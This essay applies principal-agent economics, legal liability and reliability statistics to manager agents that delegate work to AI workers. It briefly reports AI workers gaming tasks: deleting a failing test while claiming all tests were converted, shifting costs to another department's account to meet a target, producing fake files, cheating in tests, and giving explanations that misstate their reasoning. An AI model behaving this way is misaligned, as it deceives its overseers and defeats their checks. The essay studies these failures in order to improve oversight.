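A majority can't settle a dispute when each worker has a different concern. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEO-Bench, a benchmark in which a model acts as chief executive and moves money between parts of a company. Four advisers, responsible for finance, technology, operations and marketing, give it conflicting advice.

In one scenario, the company had enough cash for 8.2 months. The marketing adviser wanted to shift 20–25% of resources to a growing unit before the opportunity passed. The finance adviser warned that a large shift could make lenders review their terms, and the technology adviser said the unit couldn't yet absorb more than six percentage points. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the marketing adviser, moved 21% and scored 54 out of 100. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12% and scored 85. Two other models were more cautious, moving 6% and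 7%, and scored 61 and 68. Some weak answers in the benchmark mentioned every adviser but never chose between their concerns, which is an easy mistake for a manager to make because such an answer looks balanced.

The most common fault was moving too little money, which happened in 21 of 65 plans. The two models that were best at reconciling conflicting advice also scored highest for boldness, and across all five models the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.8. These results don't support Dai and colleagues' conclusion that models which engage more with conflicting advice act more timidly. However, the boldness score measures whether the size of a shift suited the company, so a cautious plan can score well. The scoring rules also penalise excessive caution more heavily than excessive ambition.

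CEO-Bench is weak evidence about managers. A single model worked through all four advisers' views and the chief executive's decision in one pass, so no separate workers were involved. The five models tested were small or old, and each attempted the 13 scenarios only once.

When workers offer competing answers, the manager also has to decide whether to pick one or blend them. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) found that picking the best answer worked far better, because blending diluted good arguments and introduced contradictions. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that blending worked better for open-ended research, where the useful material was spread across several workers' records. If three workers each planned the whole cloud saving, the manager should probably start from the best plan, but if they separately covered databases, servers and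 contracts, it has to combine their results.

### A fact that only one worker has

A single fact can matter more than everything the workers agree on. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts that everyone in a group knows point to the wrong answer and the decisive facts are split among the members. According to *Consilience* (2026), research on people since 1985 shows that groups in these tasks spend more time on what everyone already knows. They also find the right answer less often than groups in which every member has all the facts.

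Anthropic ran a version of this with groups of four AI agents in August 2026. The agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. In 400 episodes per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, so the agents could understand the evidence but failed to share it or act on it.

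These were groups of equals. If the workers include the decisive facts, a manager that reads every report is in a better position, because it resembles the single agent with all the facts. But a worker that can't see the other reports may not know that a fact is decisive. The manager could ask each worker to list any facts that count against its own recommendation, even if they seem minor.

Anthropic tried a hierarchy in its game-building experiment by naming one agent chief executive and telling the others to take assignments from it. This made little difference, but the games were bad under every arrangement, so the experiment had little chance of showing a benefit.

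### Managers that can ask questions

The senior agents in RI-Bench couldn't question anyone because the researchers had fixed all the material in advance, but many real managers can ask follow-up questions. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), the manager reads reports as they arrive and can assign follow-up work while other workers are still busy. If it runs out of time, it returns the findings it can support and lists the remaining gaps. An area chair that could follow up in this way could ask the three vague reviewers which passage of the paper they objected to. RI-Bench may therefore overstate how often such a manager would follow a weak majority.

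RI-Bench also made the senior agents' task easier by letting them read the original paper or court record, while a manager often has only the worker's account of the evidence. The benchmark has no matching test without a hierarchy, so it can't show whether the senior role itself caused any of the failures.

Even when managers can question workers, they don't always ask good questions. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted records of failed runs by cause. In 1,379 runs, a moderator, a supervisor or the step that combined the answers caused or worsened the failure. These included 348 runs with weak oversight, such as a supervisor that didn't ask the right follow-up questions, and 219 in which the final step produced a wrong answer despite useful information from the agents.

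Waiting for answers also uses up time. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a main agent that waited for all its workers' reports before starting to write a program. The run ended while the agent was still planning, and the result passed none of 785 tests.

A manager's questions, like a worker's, are worth asking only if the answers could change the decision. Before the manager recommends switching off the tax department's server, it should ask the worker assigned to the servers whether anyone uses it at the end of the year. It will know to ask only if the worker's report mentions the tax department.

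## The principal-agent problem and how far it fits AI workers

The manager hasn't seen the records itself, so it depends on the worker assigned to the servers to mention the tax department. Economists have studied this kind of dependence since the early 1970s, mostly between owners and managers or employers and employees. In their terms, the manager is the principal and the worker is its agent.

A principal may not know what the agent does once it has the job, such as whether the worker examined all 40 servers. This is hidden action, and it causes the problem economists call moral hazard. The principal may also be unable to observe the agent's knowledge or traits, such as how often a particular model cheats. This is hidden information, and it causes adverse selection, in which the principal chooses badly because good and bad agents look alike.

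In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes encountering hidden information while collecting data for a planning model that the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom had built to guide its investments. Factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get their own factory its share of the money. Holmström came to think the project was misguided, partly because people had a motive to shade their figures, and partly because even people with the best intentions would have struggled to produce good ones. Principal-agent theory is mainly about the motive, so how far it fits AI workers depends largely on how many of their failures come from a motive rather than from the difficulty of the task.

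### Why an order isn't enough

The basic model dates from Ross's 1973 paper, *The Economic Theory of Agency*. A principal and an agent agree on a fee that depends on the result of the agent's act. The agent then picks the act with the best expected outcome for itself under that fee, without knowing how chance will affect the result. The principal can predict how the agent will choose, so it picks the fee that works out best for itself.

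Ross argues that even if a principal can predict all this, ordering the right act directly may not work, because it is hard to check which act the agent chose. Such checks may be feasible, but they can cost more than they are worth.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, broke the cost of this difficulty into parts. Their "agency costs" are the sum of three items:

- monitoring, which is what the principal spends on watching and restricting the agent, including budgets and operating rules
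- bonding, which is what the agent spends on assurances that it won't harm the principal, or will make up for any harm
- the residual loss, which is the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from the ones that would be best for the principal

For the servers worker, the monitoring cost is the tokens the manager spends reading its log, and the bonding cost is the tokens the worker spends recording the measurements behind each change. The residual loss is the savings the worker still misses and the outages it still causes. Jensen and Meckling thought these costs arose at every level of an organisation and in any joint work, such as co-writing their paper.

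### A bonus for effort that nobody can see

Suppose a mine owner employs someone to look for gold. Success is worth 2,000 to the owner and failure 500. Effort raises the chance of success from 1/3 to 2/3 but costs the employee 30 in time and trouble. The owner sees the result but not the effort. The payoffs and odds come from *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, by Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar. The paper sets the cost of effort at 10, but that would require a bonus of only 30, not the 100 it gives, so this example uses an invented cost of 30 instead.

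Under a fixed wage, the employee would lose 30 by making an effort and gain nothing. The owner therefore pays the lowest possible wage, which is zero in this example, and expects to make

1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = 1,000

Now the owner offers a bonus b for success. The employee expects 2b/3 − 30 with effort and b/3 without it, so effort is at least as good when

b/3 ≥ 30

The smallest bonus that gets the worker to make an effort is 90. The work is then worth 1,500 on average and the bonus costs the owner 60 on average, so expected profit rises from 1,000 to 1,440.

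If the owner could see the effort, they would need to pay only 30 and the profit would be 1,470. Hidden effort therefore costs the owner 30, which the employee keeps. A camera that showed whether the employee was digging would be worth up to 30 to the owner.

The calculation makes a lot of assumptions. The employee wants money, dislikes effort, works out which choice pays better and chooses effort if they pay the same. The employee knows how to find gold, so trying harder helps. Both sides know the odds and the cost of effort in advance. Both can see the result, nobody can fake it, and the owner keeps the promise to pay. The employee doesn't mind risk, has no better offer elsewhere and can't owe the owner money after a failure.

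Without the last condition, the problem would disappear. The owner could charge the employee 1,470 for the right to keep whatever the mine produced, and the employee would have every reason to work hard. But after a failure the employee would have paid 1,470 for 500 worth of gold, a loss few employees could afford.

Most employees do mind risk, and they want compensation for pay that depends partly on luck. Holmström gives the rule for the best contract in that case when the employee chooses between high and low effort:

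1 / u′(s(x)) = λ + μ [1 − f_L(x) / f_H(x)]

Here s(x) is the pay for result x, u′ is how much the employee values a little more money at that level of pay, and f_L(x) and f_H(x) are the probabilities of the result under low and high effort. The constants λ and μ are positive and just large enough to make the employee accept the job and choose high effort. In the gold example, the bracket is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 after a success and 1 − 2 = −1 after a failure, so pay is higher after a success. If effort didn't change the odds, the bracket would be zero for every result and a fixed wage would be best.

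The rule sets pay by how strongly a result suggests that the employee made an effort. Oddly, the principal in the model already knows that the employee will choose high effort under the contract. The rule still leads to a useful test for any extra source of information. Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, showed that imperfect information improves a contract only if it adds something about what the agent did, beyond what the result already shows. The lecture illustrates this with burglary insurance. If locks affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the burglar takes, the owner should pay a fixed amount of any loss and the insurer should pay the rest.

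A manager can apply the same test even though it pays no one. If the servers worker writes a second summary based only on its first, the manager learns nothing more about what the worker did. The cloud provider's record of which servers the worker queried is far more informative, and sometimes it proves that work is missing. A worker must query a server to measure its load, so if the record shows queries to only 25 of the 40 servers, the worker didn't measure the other 15. In Holmström's model, hidden effort stops being a problem when some results are possible only if the agent slacked.

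### The part of the job that someone can measure

Employers use bonuses much less than the gold example would suggest. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) attributes this to jobs that have several parts. Teachers paid by their students' test scores may work harder but spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. A factory that pays workers by the item may get more items, but of lower quality, or end up with worn-out machines.

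In their model, the case for rewarding one activity weakens as other activities competing for the employee's attention become harder to measure. A fixed wage can be best even if the employer can measure one part of the job well and the employee would respond strongly to a bonus. The employer can also split the job, giving one person the parts that are easy to measure and another the rest. Holmström's lecture adds the example of the bank Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses.

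Nobody pays the servers worker, but a directive with one prominent number can distort its work in a similar way. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an AI system will often push whatever its objective leaves out to an extreme value. A saving of 20% is much easier to measure than "customers notice nothing". The manager could have one worker find the savings and another, with no savings target to protect, measure page speeds before and after each change.

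How much this matters depends on the model, as the wide range of cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests showed.

### Gaps in the orders, and who fills them

The gold contract covers every possible result, but most real contracts, like directives, are incomplete, meaning they don't settle what to do in every situation. So it matters who decides when something unexpected happens.

In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), the economist Herbert Simon treated employment as an agreement in which the employee accepts a wage and agrees to follow any order within a certain range. The employer chooses the order later, once it knows what it needs. The employer gains most when it can't predict which task will be best and the employee doesn't much mind which one it is.

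Chester Barnard, a telephone executive, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order's authority depends on the person who receives it. That person must understand the order, be able to carry it out, and believe that it fits both the organisation's purpose and their own interests. Barnard called the range of orders that people follow without question their "zone of indifference".

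Tomašev and colleagues' warning about compliance suggests that AI workers have a very wide zone of indifference. The manager therefore doesn't have to persuade them, but loses a check that human organisations have by default. A person told to switch off the tax department's server in December, for example, might object. An AI worker can judge whether an order fits the organisation's purpose, as Barnard describes, only if the directive states that purpose.

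Having the right to decide is also different from controlling what happens. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call these formal and real authority in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a superior and a subordinate both look into the possible projects. The superior learns enough to choose with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If only the subordinate is informed, the superior generally does best to approve its proposal, so the subordinate really decides in a share

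(1 − E) × e

of cases. If the manager has looked into 10% of the servers itself and the worker has enough information on 90%, the worker in effect decides 81% of the time, although the manager approves every change. A superior can also give up real authority when it has the information to use it, as the program chair in Xie and colleagues' tests did by almost always following the area chair.

Aghion and Tirole found that giving subordinates more freedom has an advantage, because they investigate more thoroughly when they expect to get their way. An AI worker probably wouldn't try harder for that reason. A manager should give it more freedom because it knows more, without expecting extra effort.

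### The argument for treating AI teams this way

In their January 2026 paper, Rauba and colleagues argue that a team of AI agents meets both conditions for a principal-agent problem, which are private information and goals that may diverge. They trace the private information to three sources.

Three things about an AI worker can be hard for its principal to see or understand. The first is the worker's separate context window. The second is the model itself. Anyone with access to its weights can read them, but it is very hard to predict from them what the model will do. The third is the worker's reasoning. The principal usually sees an explanation that the worker wrote afterward, which may omit or misstate the actual reasons. Future models may also do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words, which would hide it further.

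Any principal would find it hard to monitor everything a worker does. A person might need longer to check the worker's steps than to do the task. A manager agent has the time, but its context window limits how much information it can use at once.

As evidence that goals may diverge, the paper cites experiments in which models pursued aims that nobody had given them.

Rauba and colleagues conclude that developers should borrow from mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested people produce a good result. They write an agent's payoff as

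v = u(x, θ) + m

where x is the outcome that the rules select, θ is what only the agent knows, and m is a payment or penalty. The designer can't see θ but can control x and m. An employer can therefore limit what an employee is able to do, pay for good results, or both.

### Where AI workers depart from the model

The payment m is the hardest part to apply to AI workers. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who say robots "don't necessarily care about money". Developers could perhaps train an AI agent to value its own funds, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver points out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) cites a 2024 finding that promising a model a tip can improve its answers. But nobody pays the tip, so the promise probably works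 like any other change to the prompt's wording. Rewards during training can partly replace pay, but a manager can't change them when it starts a worker. The manager can still control x through the worker's permissions and tools.

Effort also affects an AI worker differently. When the worker thinks for longer, the company pays for the tokens and the worker suffers no identifiable loss. In the gold example, the company would spend the 30 and make 1,470. Developers can do roughly this with the effort setting. But if training has taught a model to stop early, it may act as if effort were a burden to it, and the setting removes only part of that tendency.

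A manager and a worker may also run on the same model. If they share an objective, the theory predicts no principal-agent problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus is then zero, and Ross found that an agent whose preferences match the principal's in the right way always picks the act that the principal wants. But economists usually assume that the principal can recognize good work, and a manager that makes the same mistakes as its worker may fail to notice them.

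Unlike a human's employer, a managing agent can start two copies of a worker on the same task and compare the results, and it can read a complete record of the worker's tool calls if the software saves them. At GPT-6 Astra's price, reading a log of 200,000 tokens costs about $2, far less than the $94,500 the company lost on its contract. The first source of private information that Rauba and colleagues describe therefore often depends on what the manager chooses to read. The other two are harder to remove, because the manager can see in a log which servers the worker queried but may not be able to see why it judged one of them idle.

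The theory also depends on agents responding to incentives in a stable way. Gabison and Xian list evidence that language models can behave differently when a prompt is repeated or reworded, or when irrelevant text is added. Much of that evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024, so the problem may be smaller now. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that designers can borrow principles from human organisations but need to adapt them to how these models behave.

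The most serious mismatch is that many failures have no motive behind them. Kolt distinguishes failures of motivation, such as a chief executive enriching themselves at the shareholders' expense, from failures of competence, such as a customer-service agent giving wrong information in an unfamiliar situation.

Suppose the employee in the gold example has misread the map and is digging in the wrong field. Effort no longer raises the chance of success above 1/3, so the expected gain from it is b × 0. No bonus, however large, can raise that to 30, so the owner needs to correct the employee's reading of the map.

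One way to sort failures is to ask whether each would still have happened if the worker had exactly the same goals as the manager.

| Failure | Would it still happen? | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A worker deletes a failing test and reports that it converted all the tests | Probably not | Hidden action |
| A worker moves server charges to another department's account to reach its savings target | Probably not | A reward for the measurable part |
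| The manager picks a model that looks reliable but often cheats | No | Hidden information |
| The manager asks for the year of a song when the user meant a novel | Yes | Communication |
| The contracts worker signs because the withdrawal reached it too late | Yes | Communication |
| A small model drops a fifth of the facts when it converts prose into a structured format | Yes | Competence |
| A senior agent sides with three vague reviews against a detailed one | Yes | Competence, in this case the principal's |

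Some cases are hard to classify. The fake files in Guo and colleagues' tests, for example, could reflect what training rewarded or a failure to take the error seriously. There is also no good estimate of how many failures belong in each group, because classifications such as Cemri and colleagues' sort failures by what went wrong, not by motive.

### How the defenders could reply

Rauba and colleagues answer some of these objections themselves. One objection is that even people aren't the rational maximisers of economic theory. They reply that developers explicitly train AI agents to optimise an objective, so the assumption may suit AI agents better than it suits people. This reply is only partly convincing, because training selects for behaviour that scored well on past tasks and can leave a model with habits that don't maximise anything in its current task.

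They also reply to the idea that better technology will let a manager see everything. They cite the limits on reading a model's internals and repeat that a manager that could see everything would have little reason to delegate. But even if the manager read every log, speed and restricted access to tools would still be reasons to delegate.

Their best reply to the point about motives would be the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell's argument, which Kolt quotes, that a gap between the goal designers specify and the one they really have is enough to create a principal-agent problem. A worker told only to save 20% has a different goal from the finance head, even if it runs on the manager's own model and has no ambitions. On this view, a bad directive itself makes goals diverge, so the theory covers far more failures than the table suggests.

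That argument holds for goals that the directive states too narrowly, which is why the lesson about test scores carries over so well. It doesn't help when a worker has the right goal but a wrong belief, such as mistaking a novel for a song. Calling that an agency cost is reasonable, because the finance head loses money either way, but the label doesn't identify what the manager should fix. A manager should use the theory to decide what to check and which numbers not to turn into targets. For misread directives, asking the worker how it understood the task will help more.

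### Who answers for a misread order

The finance head, the manager and the worker form two principal-agent relationships, because the manager is both the finance head's agent and the worker's principal. Agency costs therefore arise twice, in addition to the control loss that builds up along any chain of delegation. The finance head, at the top, is usually the least informed of the three. Kolt asks whether a worker should report problems only to the agent that created it or also to the person at the top, and what it should do if their interests conflict.

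The law has long had rules on when a human agent may delegate work and who is then responsible for it. Kolt draws on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US common law. It defines a subagent as someone an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The agent may normally appoint one only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. The appointing agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

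The Restatement also requires an agent with unclear orders to infer, "in a reasonable manner", what the principal wants done, and in some circumstances to ask. The agent owes the principal loyalty too, so it can't exploit a gap in the orders for its own benefit. The principal therefore doesn't have to write out every prohibition.

The databases worker read "without affecting customers" as "cause no outages". Suppose the worker and its manager were both people. The fault would lie mainly in the manager's wording if that reading was reasonable, and with the worker if it wasn't. Either way, the manager would probably have to answer to the finance head, whether for its own wording or for the worker's conduct.

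This reasoning applies to AI agents only by analogy. According to the Restatement, a computer program can't legally be a principal or an agent and is "at present" an instrument of the people who use it. Legal scholars disagree about whether that should change. For now, a manager agent has no money to pay damages and nobody can sue it, so a person or a company has to be responsible.

Gabison and Xian examine who that might be under US law when an AI system harms an outsider, such as a customer whose records a worker deletes. They describe several grounds on which a court might hold someone liable:

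| Ground | Who might be liable | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent selection | The company that chose the AI agent | Whether it took reasonable care in choosing |
| Negligent supervision | The company that used it | Whether it took reasonable care in monitoring and controlling it |
| Vicarious liability | The company that used it | Whether the agent acted within its assigned role, even if the company was careful |
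| Product liability | The software provider | Usually whether a defect caused the harm, however careful the provider was |
| Negligent service | The software provider | Whether it provided the service with reasonable care |

Gabison and Xian think that if the company picks the manager and the manager picks the workers, a bad choice of worker is more likely to count as negligent supervision by the company than as negligent selection. The amount of supervision the law requires depends on the risk. An agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials needs more supervision than an agent that books a holiday.

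When several agents from different providers work together, it may be impossible to tell whose error caused the harm. A court can then hold each party liable for the full amount, so the victim can sue any of them. Gabison and Xian also warn that placing all the liability on the orchestrator would give no one a reason to improve the subagents. They recommend that the companies involved divide the risk in advance by contract.

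The loss from the unwanted cloud contract, by contrast, falls on the company that gave the order. Its chances of recovering any of the $94,500 would depend mostly on its agreement with the AI provider and on the records. If the log shows that the manager's withdrawal consisted only of "let's hold off for now", the company will find it hard to blame the worker's model. Good records would also help against an outsider's claim, because the company would need to show why it chose that model for the job and how it supervised the model.

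## How a manager can learn each worker's reliability and biases

The records that help a company defend its choice of model are also useful to the manager. If the manager notes how each job turned out, it can learn which workers to trust with which tasks and how to correct those whose mistakes follow a pattern.

Reliability is how often a worker's result is right for a given kind of task. Bias is error in a consistent direction, which the manager can subtract once it knows the size. For example, one worker's savings forecasts might run $15,000 a year too high, give or take $3,000, while another's are right on average but typically miss by $10,000. Once the manager subtracts $15,000 from the first worker's forecasts, they typically miss by only $3,000, which makes them much more useful than the second worker's, though they were less accurate before the correction.

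The manager should keep one record for each combination of model, instructions, tools and effort setting, because an individual worker doesn't last the way an employee does. Every worker with the same combination can add to the same record. The manager also has to save the record outside its context window, because its next run may start without any memory of this one. Tracking reliability takes little space, since two counts per kind of task are enough.

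### Models differ in how often they guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that measures both a model's knowledge and its ability to recognise gaps in it. The test's hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

When the testing company Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. In September 2026, the company reported hallucination rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. The differences between models don't seem to depend much on the choice of questions. In the October 2026 version of the test, net scores on the public questions and on a private set had a correlation of 0.991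 across 86 models.

A worker that knows more can still give less reliable answers. If one worker knows the answer to 80% of the manager's questions, guesses wrongly on half of the rest and leaves the others unanswered, about 11% of the answers it gives will be wrong. If another knows only 60% but guesses wrongly on just 4% of the rest, under 3% of its answers will be wrong. The second worker leaves far more questions unanswered, but the manager can see which ones and send them elsewhere.

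### Estimating reliability from a few jobs

A worker that has succeeded in 8 of 10 jobs has a success rate of 80% so far. But the raw rate is a poor guide when there are few jobs, since one success in one job would give 100%. A simple fix is to begin with a uniform prior, which treats every true success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any evidence arrives. After s successes in n jobs, the estimate is

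(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For 8 successes in 10 jobs it gives 9/12, or 0.75.

Now suppose that seven of the ten jobs were database tasks, which all succeeded, and three were server tasks, of which one succeeded. The estimates are 8/9, or 0.89, for database tasks and 2/5, or 0.40, for server tasks. The overall estimate of 0.75 is too low for database tasks and too high for server tasks, so a manager that relied on it would keep giving this worker server tasks that it would probably fail.

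*CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) turns this idea into a system for delegation that keeps a separate estimate for each worker, skill and context. The context records how hard a task is, whether its steps depend on one another and whether it needs tools.

Qiao starts from the worker's own claim about its ability, rather than a uniform prior, and gives that claim a small weight. If a worker claims a 90% success rate and the claim counts as two jobs, one success in three server tasks gives an estimate of 0.56, compared with 0.40 under the uniform prior. After 10 successes in 30 tasks, the claim hardly matters, since the two estimates are 0.37 and 0.34. An overconfident worker can therefore mislead the manager only briefly.

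The system also penalises thin evidence. It scores each worker as

μ − 0.5 × √u

where μ is the estimate and u is its variance, a measure of uncertainty that shrinks as results accumulate. With a uniform prior, a worker with one success in one job has an estimate of 0.67, slightly above the 0.64 of a worker with six in nine. But the first estimate is much less certain, so after the penalty the scores are 0.55 and 0.57 and the more experienced worker gets the job. The coordinating agent delegates only if another agent's score beats its own by more than 0.05.

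Two models that perform about equally on easy work can differ a lot on hard work. In a set of 200 programming problems, GPT-4o solved 91.2% of the easy ones and 38.0% of the hard ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 89.5% and 56.5%. Qiao then tested the full system with two workers on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems from software projects. One worker specialised in quick local edits and the other in navigating a large project.

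| How the system chose a worker | All problems solved | Isolated problems | Problems with linked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate per skill | 22.3% | 32.1% | 8.4% |
| Separate estimates by context | 26.5% | 32.8% | 18.2% |
| Separate estimates and the penalty | 31.4% | 33.5% | 24.8% |

Almost all the gain came from problems with linked steps. When the manager used a single estimate of each worker's reliability, the quick editor's success on isolated problems led the manager to assign it work it was bad at.

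On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, accuracy rose from 38.1% with one estimate per skill to 44.2% with estimates by difficulty. The 44.2% is inconsistent with the question counts in the paper, which would give an overall accuracy of only about 40% even if the system had answered every level 2 question correctly. Qiao may have swapped the counts for levels 2 and 3. If so, the gain on the hardest level, from 5.1% to 18.0%, comes from about three more correct answers per run. The models are also from 2024, so the results are better evidence for keeping separate records by difficulty than for the size of the benefit today.

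Too many contexts leave each one with too few results. When Qiao used 12 contexts on GAIA instead of 3, accuracy fell to 39.5%, which erased most of the gain from using contexts. The labels also have to be reasonably accurate. On SWE-bench Lite, the system solved 29.5% of problems when 70% of the labels were right, but it did slightly worse than with a single estimate when only 50% were right. A manager with few past results should probably start with two or three broad kinds of task and split them only when the results clearly differ.

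### Correcting a biased forecast

To estimate a worker's bias, the manager needs cases where it later learned the right answer. For savings forecasts, it can check the cloud bill after the change. Suppose the manager has audited four of a worker's forecasts, and they were too high by an average of $15,000 a year. Part of that error could be chance, so subtracting the full $15,000 from the worker's next forecast would probably overcorrect.

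How much to subtract depends on two other numbers. The first, τ, is how much bias usually varies from worker to worker. The second, σ, is how much one worker's errors vary from job to job. If the manager starts by assuming that the bias is probably near zero, its estimate after n audits is

estimated bias = average error × n / (n + σ²/τ²)

When τ and σ are both 10, the fraction is 4/5 and the estimated bias is 12, so the manager should read a forecast of 80 as 68. With the same average error of 15, it would subtract 7.5 after one audit and a little over 14 after twenty.

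The corrected forecast is still uncertain by about $11,000 in either direction, mostly because the worker's errors vary from job to job. The manager should give the finance head a range, such as $57,000 to $79,000, instead of $68,000 alone.

The formula assumes that the worker is off by a similar amount each time. If the worker instead overstates every saving by about 20%, the error will be much bigger on a large forecast than on a small one, and the manager should correct by a percentage. Plotting the audited errors against the size of the forecasts would show whether the errors are closer to a fixed amount or a fixed percentage. The manager also has to audit forecasts at random. If it audits only those that look too good, it will find large errors and overestimate the bias.

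A manager could tell the worker that its forecasts run high, rather than correct them itself. That might work, but doing both is risky because the worker may lower its next forecast, and the manager would then subtract the same bias again.

### Choosing the wording for each worker

Workers can also be biased in how they read directives. A manager that asks for a "light" reduction in server capacity might get a cut of 5% from one worker and 20% from another. If it records what each worker did after each wording, it can build a table of average cuts in capacity like this one, which uses invented numbers.

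| Worker | "Light" | "Moderate" | "Heavy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 8% | 20% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 35% | 60% |

To get a 20% reduction, the manager should ask worker A for a heavy reduction, worker B for a moderate one and worker C for a light one. It doesn't have to decide which worker understands "moderate" correctly.

In this case it would be better for the manager to write "20%". The table is more useful for directives without a natural unit, such as how critically to review a plan or how heavily to edit a report. Even then, the manager needs some way to measure the result, such as the share of sentences the worker changed.

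A manager can fill in the table much more easily for AI workers than for employees, because it can give the same directive to ten fresh workers on a test copy of the system and compare what they do. It should record the spread as well as the average, because a worker that cuts 5% half the time and 35% the other half has the same average as one that always cuts 20%.

Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) uses a similar table for reports instead of orders. The table gives the probability that an observer, such as a doctor rating a patient, will record each answer for each true condition. A manager can use such a table to interpret a worker's labels. Say that 10 of the company's 40 servers are idle, and the worker labels 90% of idle servers and 20% of busy ones as "idle". It will mark 9 idle servers and 6 busy ones as idle, so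 only 60% of the servers it marks are idle.

Dawid and Skene's method can estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers, as long as several observers judge the same cases. It starts with a rough guess at each answer and uses the guesses to estimate the error rates. It then improves the guesses by giving more weight to observers with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. But the method assumes that observers make mistakes independently. If most of the workers run on one model and share a mistake, the method will treat the mistake as the truth and overestimate the error rates of any worker that disagrees.

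### Trying new workers while the work continues

A manager that always picks the worker with the highest estimate may never discover a better one. With a uniform prior, an untested worker has an estimate of 0.50, so the manager would never choose it over the worker with 8 successes in 10, whose estimate is 0.75. One success would raise the new worker's estimate only to 0.67, and it would need three in a row to overtake. The manager should therefore try the new worker only if it is prepared to give that worker several jobs.

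Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend treating the choice of worker as what statisticians call a bandit problem, after the gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown odds. They argue that a separate controller should estimate how likely each worker is to succeed, update that estimate after every result, and seek another opinion only when its expected benefit justifies the resources it would use. They say the language models themselves don't need to reason about probabilities correctly.

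One suggested method is Thompson sampling. For each worker, the controller draws a random success rate from the range that fits the worker's record, with more likely rates drawn more often. It then gives the job to the worker with the highest draw. In the example, the untested worker would get the next job 25% of the time. After one failure its chance would drop to 8%, and after one success it would rise to 42%. This method gives a new worker a fair trial without assigning it much of the work.

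This is nearly the opposite of Qiao's penalty, which makes a worker less likely to get a job when there is little evidence about it. In a simulated context where the specialists had no record and were slightly worse than a generalist, Thompson sampling still chose a specialist 4.5% of the time, while Qiao's system never did. The better method depends on how much work remains. The penalty makes sense for a single important job, because the manager will have no later jobs in which to use what it learns. If hundreds of similar jobs will follow, the manager can reasonably try new workers, preferably on small tasks whose mistakes it can undo.

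Papamarkou and colleagues also deal with reports that aren't independent. Suppose the manager thinks a program has an even chance of working, and a tester says "it works" four times as often for working programs as for broken ones. A positive report raises the odds to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. A second positive report from an independent tester would raise them to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second tester is a copy of the first, the manager should count its report only partly. At half weight, the second report raises the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%.

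The paper by Papamarkou and colleagues contains an argument and worked designs, but no experiments showing that such a controller beats a manager that simply uses its judgement. They accept that ordinary prompting works well on short, low-stakes jobs. They also accept that turning a worker's free text into a probability is difficult, and that doing it badly can make the controller overconfident.

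Average success isn't everything a manager cares about. Oliver, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a bandit method called BOT-Orch that also considers the spread of a worker's results. It scores each worker as

r − λw

where r is the average reward, w is the distance between the worker's usual results and the results the task calls for, and λ sets how much that distance counts. The distance is roughly how far the results would have to move to match the target.

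For example, two workers might both cut costs by 20% on average. If the first always cuts either 18% or 22%, its results are 2 points from a steady 20%. If the second cuts nothing half the time and 40% the other half, its results are 20 points away. With λ at 0.5, the first worker scores 19 and the second scores 10, although an ordinary bandit method would rate them equally.

BOT-Orch did better than the alternatives in five simulated settings, but the main measure there favors it by subtracting the distance that only BOT-Orch tries to reduce. In a more convincing test, it sent each of 114 patients from a breast cancer data set to either a classifier or a simulated human expert. Its accuracy was 98.0%, compared with 90.7% without the distance term. When the data changed halfway through, the figures were 99.3% and 90.5%. None of the workers was a language model, and Oliver and colleagues note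 that a suitable target may be hard to define for open-ended work.

### Whether written profiles of workers help

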